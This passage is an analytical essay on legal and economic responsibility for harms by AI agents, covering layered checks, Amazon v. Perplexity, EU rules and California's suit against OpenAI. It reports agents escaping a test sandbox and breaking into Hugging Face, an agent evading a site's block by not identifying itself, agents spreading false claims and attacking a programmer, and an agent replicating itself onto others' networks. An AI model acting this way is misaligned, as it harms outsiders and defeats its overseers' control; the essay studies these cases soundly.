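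Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that a dangerous activity shouldn't escape strict liability just because it is common, and gives hunting and construction as examples. Running an agent may soon be just as common. Alternatively, Shavell (1980) notes that a negligence rule combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could make both sides behave efficiently. For agents, the tax could be a small charge for each message to a stranger, although someone would have to collect it and charges for ordinary email have never caught on.

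### Why recipients can't just pay the deployer to stop

In theory, the parties could solve the problem by bargaining. Calabresi and Melamed discuss the argument that if negotiation cost nothing and everyone had perfect information, people would reach an efficient arrangement whichever side the law favored. Suppose the deployer could remove 120 uninterested people from its list of 300 in half an hour. This would save them two hours of reading in total, so the recipients as a group would gain by paying for the half hour.

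But each recipient would save only 24 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes to write to the deployer. They don't know who the other recipients are, or that the messages are coming. Anyone who refused to contribute would benefit anyway.

When nobody is sure who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily correct a mistake by paying someone else to act. That will usually be the deployer, because one organization can hire a reviewer or pay a filtering service more easily than 300 strangers can together.

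A mail provider may be able to prevent the harm with less work than deployers can, because it already acts for millions of recipients. If a provider spent 1,000 hours on a filter that stopped unwanted campaigns from 1,000 deployers, that would be one hour per deployer, compared with the 10 hours each deployer would need to review its own 300 messages. Shared filters accounted for most of the progress against spam for much the same reason. But this works only if the filter can recognize the messages, which is harder when an agent writes each one individually.

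Each end may also rely on the other to prevent the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. One of their examples is a person drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank. A precaution by one party also protects the other from liability, so both do too little. Similarly, a deployer may assume that spam filters will catch its agent's mistakes, while a mail provider assumes that deployers check their agents' work.

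Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines work better than liability in this situation, because a regulator can fine carelessness whether or not an accident follows. Their comparison assumes an ideal regulator, free of problems such as industry influence. They also analyze a rule that lets a party that takes a precaution recover its cost from the other party. Under that rule, a mail provider could build the filter and charge deployers for it.

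Splitting losses can also leave both sides with too little reason to prevent them. Under the UK's equal split of fraud losses, a payment firm that expects to bear £5,000 of a £10,000 loss won't spend £6,000 to prevent it, even though doing so would save the two firms £4,000 in total.

### Two checks in a row

Where checks are cheap, the deployer and the recipient can each have one. If the check at the origin stops a share *a* of bad actions, and the recipient's check stops a share *b* of those that remain, the share that gets through is

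(1 − a) × (1 − b)

If the origin and the recipient each stop 80% of the bad actions that reach them, the origin lets through 200 of every 1,000 and the recipient lets through 40 of those, or 4% of the total. Two mediocre checks can therefore do better than one good one, which would have to stop 96% of bad actions to match them.

The recipient's check prevents less harm as the check at the origin improves. It would stop 800 of the 1,000 bad actions by itself, but only 160 if an equally good check at the origin had already stopped 800. If the recipient's check is expensive to run, it may no longer be worth having.

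Other precautions make each other more useful. Signing an agent's messages prevents little harm by itself, but it lets the recipient's filter look up the deployer's reputation. In Shavell's table, too, the recipient's precaution reduces expected harm by 3 when the recipient acts alone and by 4 when the deployer also takes care.

The formula is easy to misuse because *b* is the share the recipient's check stops among the actions the origin missed, which are usually the difficult ones. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 bad actions are obvious and 200 are subtle, and that each check catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Either check alone would stop 80%, as before, but together they do much worse than the simple calculation predicts:

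| Bad actions | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Left after the origin's check | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Left after the recipient's check | 2 | 128 | 130 |

The recipient's check now stops 70 of the 200 actions that reach it, so *b* is 35% and 13% of the bad actions get through instead of 4%. If both checks missed exactly the same cases, *b* would be zero and the recipient's check would add nothing.

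In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers and auto mode, both checks at the origin, missed the same commands more often than chance would predict. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they blocked only 6.

Two checks are more likely to miss the same cases if they run on the same model or read the same text than if they use different information. Sage could have compared its agents' claims about Heifer International with the charity's refusals, which no mail filter had. Recipients know what they agreed to receive, but Sage didn't. A deployer that wants a useful second check should therefore look for one that uses different evidence, even if it catches fewer cases overall.

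Using two checks also increases false positives. If each check wrongly stops 2% of harmless messages, and the checks' errors are independent, together they would stop 396 out of 10,000 harmless messages, compared with 200 for one check.

### What a model can't see about an email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that most defenses against the misuse of AI belong outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to lure someone into opening a harmful link or attachment.

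A phishing email may contain nothing suspicious. It might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, and the criminal doesn't need to show that page to the model that writes the email. The model can't distinguish the request from one for an ordinary business or marketing email, so a developer could prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. Email scanners can examine the link itself and check it against lists of dangerous links.

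In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse belong downstream of the model. An attacker may use AI to search social media, choose targets and write persuasive messages. Each task is harmless by itself, and only the attacker's own software contains the plan that connects them. A developer could give the model much more information about the user to help it judge intent, but that would expose personal data to theft. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defenses against models that act against their users' wishes also belong downstream, in measures such as better-protected infrastructure.

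This argument is strong when the deployer is a criminal. A phisher who deploys an agent knows what the email is for and won't check it to protect the victim. Developers' restrictions don't solve the problem either, because a criminal can switch to an open model, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Recipients therefore need defenses even if every honest deployer is careful. Once a mail provider has built a filter, scanning one more message costs very little.

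The argument is much weaker for honest deployers, who usually have the context the model lacks. Sage knew its agents' goal and could read everything they did. An agent also has more context than a model that only writes a requested email. The agent that emailed Rob Pike had chosen him itself, so its context included the email's purpose but not whether Pike wanted it. An attacker can still hide a plan from an agent by splitting the work among several agents or accounts.

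Narayanan and Kapoor also use "downstream" to mean outside the model, which includes much of what a deployer does. A company that reads its agent's emails before they go out is using a downstream defense in their sense, although it is checking at the origin. So their case against relying on the model is not a reason to move checks from deployers to recipients.

They make some exceptions for developers. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which may include hundreds of requests, and use a completed attack as evidence of what the user intended. They cite the least-cost avoider principle to support requiring such companies to monitor and report misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their first article, agrees with many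 of their points but objects to any blanket rule because the best place to intervene varies from case to case.

### Recipients who never agreed

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They write that developers should morally bear some of that cost because they profit from AI's beneficial uses, but that the law has no tool to make them. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say one advantage of stronger defenses across society is that these impose no costs on AI companies. They also acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended now and would need investment.

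Comparing total losses also ignores who bears them. In the example with 300 messages, letting strangers lose 5 hours took less time overall than having the deployer spend 10, but the deployer chose to send the messages, which the strangers never asked for. Shavell's 2002 text mostly leaves fairness out of the analysis for simplicity, and assumes that taxes can correct any unfair distribution of costs. It seems unlikely that a tax system would compensate people for the time they lose because their email addresses are well known.

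Calabresi and Melamed give fairness a larger role. They argue that the state must decide who is entitled to what before anyone can calculate who should avoid a harm. For example, it must decide whether one neighbor is entitled to make noise or the other is entitled to silence. That decision makes one neighbor richer and the other poorer. They then distinguish three ways to protect an entitlement. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, anyone may take it by paying a price the state sets. If an entitlement is *inalienable*, the holder may not sell it.

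If a liability rule protected people's attention, a deployer could interrupt anyone by paying perhaps 21 cents per half minute, the rate used in the spam estimates. Many people would reasonably find that insulting. A property rule would require the deployer to get permission first, but a request for permission is itself an unsolicited message. For email, the practical compromise may be to let a stranger write once and to treat silence or a refusal as final.

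Who should act is also a separate question from who should pay. If a mail provider can stop unwanted messages more cheaply than deployers can, it makes sense for the provider to run the filter, but deployers could still pay for it. This would answer much of the fairness objection, provided that deployers can be identified and the fees don't cost more to collect than they bring in.

However, payment can't make up for every harm, and some harms are complete as soon as the action arrives. If an agent posts a private medical record online, the patient can't make strangers who have read it forget it. The patient isn't the recipient of the agent's action, so they had no opportunity to filter it. In the formula for two checks, *b* is therefore zero, and the patient's protection depends entirely on the deployer and the site that published the record.

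Heifer International was in a similar position. It had already told the AI Village agents no, which was all it could do, and it had no way to keep their false claim about Heifer from reaching other organizations' inboxes.

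## How does the law divide responsibility between deployers and recipients?

Heifer International took no further action after refusing AI Village's agents, but Amazon sued an AI company after refusing it twice. The lawsuit led to one of the first rulings by an American appeals court on who is responsible when an agent goes where the recipient doesn't want it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Perplexity is therefore the developer, the shopper is the deployer and Amazon is the recipient.

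Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterward. But the Assistant did not identify itself as an agent when it requested pages. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's identifying text after Amazon first blocked it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA provision Amazon used required it to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On March 9, 2026, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that the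 customers' permission was not enough, because Amazon had not given its own. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction before it took effect.

The appeal depended on how the Assistant communicates. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, and the browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

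Amazon argued that the route made no difference because Perplexity's servers choose the steps and the Assistant acts much more independently than an ordinary browser. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the store.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on August 4, 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) starts from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies, and the Assistant is only a tool. Accessing a computer means entering it, and on these facts the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity only exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's machine. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

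The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken the CFAA, prosecutors might have been able to charge shoppers who used Perplexity with helping. They doubted that Congress wanted this. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor.

In 2016 the same court had held a company called Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, Power's own systems caused those messages directly on Facebook, without going through a user's computer. Cooley concludes that developers face more legal risk when their agents don't use the user's computer as a relay.

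This distinction is odd from a recipient's point of view, because two agents could place the same order and cause the same trouble, but only the developer whose servers contact the store directly would be at much risk under the CFAA. The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on users' computers, even though that doesn't make the agents behave better.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under two computer-access laws. They did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as entering the site, or whether Perplexity could be liable in *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass.

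Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the judges considered rather abstract. A recipient with a large server bill or stolen data would have stronger evidence of harm.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, and if the statement concerns the route of communication, the question of access could come up again.

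Amazon also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, that weekend. In a popup, Amazon told users who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorized agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to as customers.

As Smith notes in a footnote, a site can therefore still block agents by technical means and forbid them in its terms of service. However, a contract binds only those who accept it. Amazon's customers accept its conditions, but Rob Pike had no agreement with Sage.

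Amazon's contract most clearly binds its own customers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), McCarthy welcomes the ruling, but the law professor Eric Goldman asks in added comments where it leaves users, whom Amazon might now sue instead. Suing them one at a time would rarely be worthwhile. If Amazon spent $50,000 on tools to block an agent that 10,000 customers use, each customer's share would be $5, far below the CFAA's $5,000 minimum.

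Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites could turn any preference into a legal barrier, people would have to check the terms of every site they visit. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and server owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what each developer does for its users, which could produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

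A recipient without a contract would have to rely on tort, which an older email case suggests can be difficult. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six mass emails criticizing Intel to as many as 35,000 of its staff and evaded the company's attempts to block him. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that this was not trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails neither damaged nor slowed them. The time employees lost did not count as harm to the machines. By the same reasoning, Pike's lost attention would not count either, though it might well be trespass when the misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods a company's servers.

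### What EU law requires at the origin

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Article 14 requires developers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

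These duties address some weaknesses of human approval, such as reviewers who don't understand what they are approving. But neither article limits how many decisions a person may have to review in an hour, so a deployer could appoint a well-trained overseer and then overload them with requests.

Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley reports that this law came into force on July 27. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The trade association Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into other products.

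Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. It mainly protects people a system makes decisions about. If the agent Mona is still choosing among job applicants at the Stockholm café in December 2027, that work will probably count as high-risk. Andon Labs would then have to assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants about it. Annex III does not cover ordering eggs or writing to the police. An overseer appointed for the hiring might notice a bad letter to the police, but Article 14 addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a foolish letter rarely threatens.

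The Act does protect some outsiders. Annex III includes AI that helps keep electricity and water supplies safe, which benefits everyone who uses them. The Act also requires developers to ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. This would have added little for Pike, because the email he received was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist who runs an agent at home has no duties under Article 26.

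The EU's new product liability directive governs compensation for harm. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. A deployer usually isn't liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product.

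The directive covers bystanders as well as customers. If a defective agent wiped a stranger's family photos, the stranger could claim the cost of the lost data from the developer. The claimant has to show a defect, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

But many of the harms agents cause fall outside these rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data that they didn't use professionally. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive because it is a company, and Pike couldn't because the directive doesn't cover annoyance. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would have to show a medically recognized psychological injury. He might have a defamation claim instead,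 but he would first need to know whom to sue.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing whether general laws already impose a duty at the origin. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The suit appears to be the first by an American state over the break-in at Hugging Face that July, according to the BBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

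The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without the protections it puts on released models, and of missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

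According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is little help in judging the danger without details of each case, which the state accuses OpenAI of withholding. The two sides also differ on who discovered the July attack. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an alert in OpenAI's own systems.

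One legal basis for the suit is *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or a river. California has to show that OpenAI's testing threatened the public and not just the companies its agents broke into. The 80 alleged incidents would help show this if they were serious. The other basis is the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to the public.

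The complaint doesn't name California's computer-access law among its main legal grounds. The state doesn't give a reason, but both that law and the CFAA are aimed at deliberate intrusion, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Laws written for human hackers are hard to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to.

The California Attorney General argues that businesses, governments and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This fairness argument could hold even if recipients were the least-cost avoiders. But the state seeks penalties and an order to change OpenAI's practices, not damages for Hugging Face. Even if California wins, the companies that defended themselves in July may have to bring their own claims to recover what they spent.

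A separate California law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. Under that law, developers report to a state office, so a report might not have reached Hugging Face anyway.

### When the victim was careless

A company that sues over an agent's break-in may recover less, or nothing, if its own security was careless. A few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, still follow the old rule of *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who was at all careless gets nothing. Most places now reduce the victim's compensation in proportion to its fault. California does this however careless the victim was (*pure comparative negligence*), while many other states deny compensation once the victim's share of the fault reaches half, or in some states exceeds it (*modified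 comparative negligence*).

Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage to a company that had left an old password active. The company would recover these amounts:

| Company's share of the fault | Contributory negligence | Modified comparative | Pure comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

Victims also have to limit the damage once they know about it. If a deployer warned the company that an agent had found the password, and the company left the password active for another week, the company probably couldn't recover damages for that week's losses. Prompt notice therefore benefits the deployer as well as the recipient.

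These rules apply mainly to accidents. A victim's carelessness usually doesn't reduce what an intentional wrongdoer owes, so the old password would probably not have reduced the company's claim against a human hacker who used it on purpose. If an agent does the same damage and nobody intended the break-in, a court may treat the case as negligence and award the company less because of the password.

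Courts could expect more from recipients as defenses improve. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the boats had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that ignored free controls on automated traffic.

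There is also a respectable argument against expecting recipients to protect themselves. In *LeRoy Fibre v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), flax that a company had stored on its own land beside a railroad caught fire. The US Supreme Court held that the company had no duty to keep its flax out of reach of sparks from carelessly run trains. Otherwise the railroad's carelessness would have limited what its neighbors could do with their own land. People with websites and email addresses can make the same argument about carelessly run agents.

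The expectation that recipients protect themselves will probably grow for organizations but not much for individuals. A hospital already has to fix known security flaws and restrict access to private files because of human hackers, so requiring the same precautions against agents adds little to its burden. It would be much harder to argue that Pike should have hidden his email address. It would also be unfair to expect every recipient to detect agents specifically while agents can pass for ordinary visitors.

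### People with no way to object

Some outsiders need a correction more than money, and many never learn that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents for ways to challenge an agent's action. These were 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, all published since 2020. They chose documents with enough detail to study, so the sample doesn't represent all agents.

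One person did most of the classification, and the paper reports no check by a second person. For each document, the coder recorded whether a function was clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent. A feedback form didn't count as a clear way to contest an action unless the document also described how someone would review the complaint.

Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the documents, partly described in 15 and unclear in 18, so the builders and researchers were often aware that an agent might affect customers or colleagues. But only one document clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can challenge, not a description of an agent. Only two clearly described how to undo or repair an action's effects. Even if a company has an unpublished procedure, an outsider can hardly use it.

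Shi and DiFranzo suggest what an affected person would need. Suppose an agent changes a group booking and cancels another passenger's seat. That passenger needs to know that an agent did it, which organization is responsible, what authority the agent claimed and how to get the seat back. A reference number would let the airline find the action in its records. The passenger doesn't need the agent's full log, which might contain other people's private information.

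None of this would be difficult for an airline, which already has a booking reference and a way to reach its passengers. It is much harder when an agent acts through several companies' systems. A coworker may see only that a shared record has changed, and the company that holds the record may not know that an agent changed it.

The EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the supplier who got Mona's emails headed "EMERGENCY" could not.

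### Registering agents through companies

Lawsuits and complaints both need someone to answer them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard it can be to find that person, using a fictional case set in 2030. A user lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the connection gets faster. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using other people's networks, including a defense contractor's. By then some of the agents no longer exist, the others insist they followed the user's settings, and nobody recognizes the agent that approved the change.

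Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification. *Thin identity* connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick identity* distinguishes agents by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They think thick identity is necessary because deployers can't fully control agents that make many decisions nobody reviews.

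One proposal is a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognize its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. A registry would link the certificate to the owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The A-corp would also own the computing power and money its agents need. If it had to pay damages, the agents would have less to spend on their goals, which would give them a reason to avoid causing harm. They would also have a reason to keep agents with different goals from using the certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear, leaving those whose agents pursue consistent goals.

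Less drastically, banks, shops and websites could demand identification before dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough and that the law should require registration. Their example suggests one reason, which is that an agent can harm someone who never agreed to deal with it. A bank can refuse to lend to an unidentified agent, but the defense contractor had no chance to ask for identification. A shop that insists on registration may also lose sales, while much of the benefit goes to strangers the agent might otherwise have harmed.

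The proposal is far from current law. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's agent as a tool, while an A-corp would give agents something close to their own legal personality. Arbel and colleagues defend the proposal on practical grounds against the possible objection that it treats software as human. They argue that their case doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, since the law already uses penalties to influence ordinary corporations, which have no feelings either.

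They also consider two objections about power. An agent might behave well only until it is strong enough to ignore the law, and A-corps could gradually take control of the economy from people. Letting agents manage property seems likely to increase the second risk, even if humans remain the legal owners.

A more immediate problem is that many harmful actions don't need legal recognition. An agent needs a valid certificate to take out a loan in an A-corp's name, but not to send an email or guess a password. A careless deployer could leave the certificate off, and the recipient would be no better able to find the person responsible. To prevent this, registration would have to be a condition for getting something every agent needs, such as computing power, and even then an agent could run on its owner's machine.

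An A-corp may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If it has $10,000 and causes $1 million of damage, it can lose only the $10,000, and its victims can recover the rest only if a court holds the owners responsible. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, had $4.75. The law could require owners to buy insurance, as most places do for cars, but this would give the owners of cheap, risky agents another reason not to register them.
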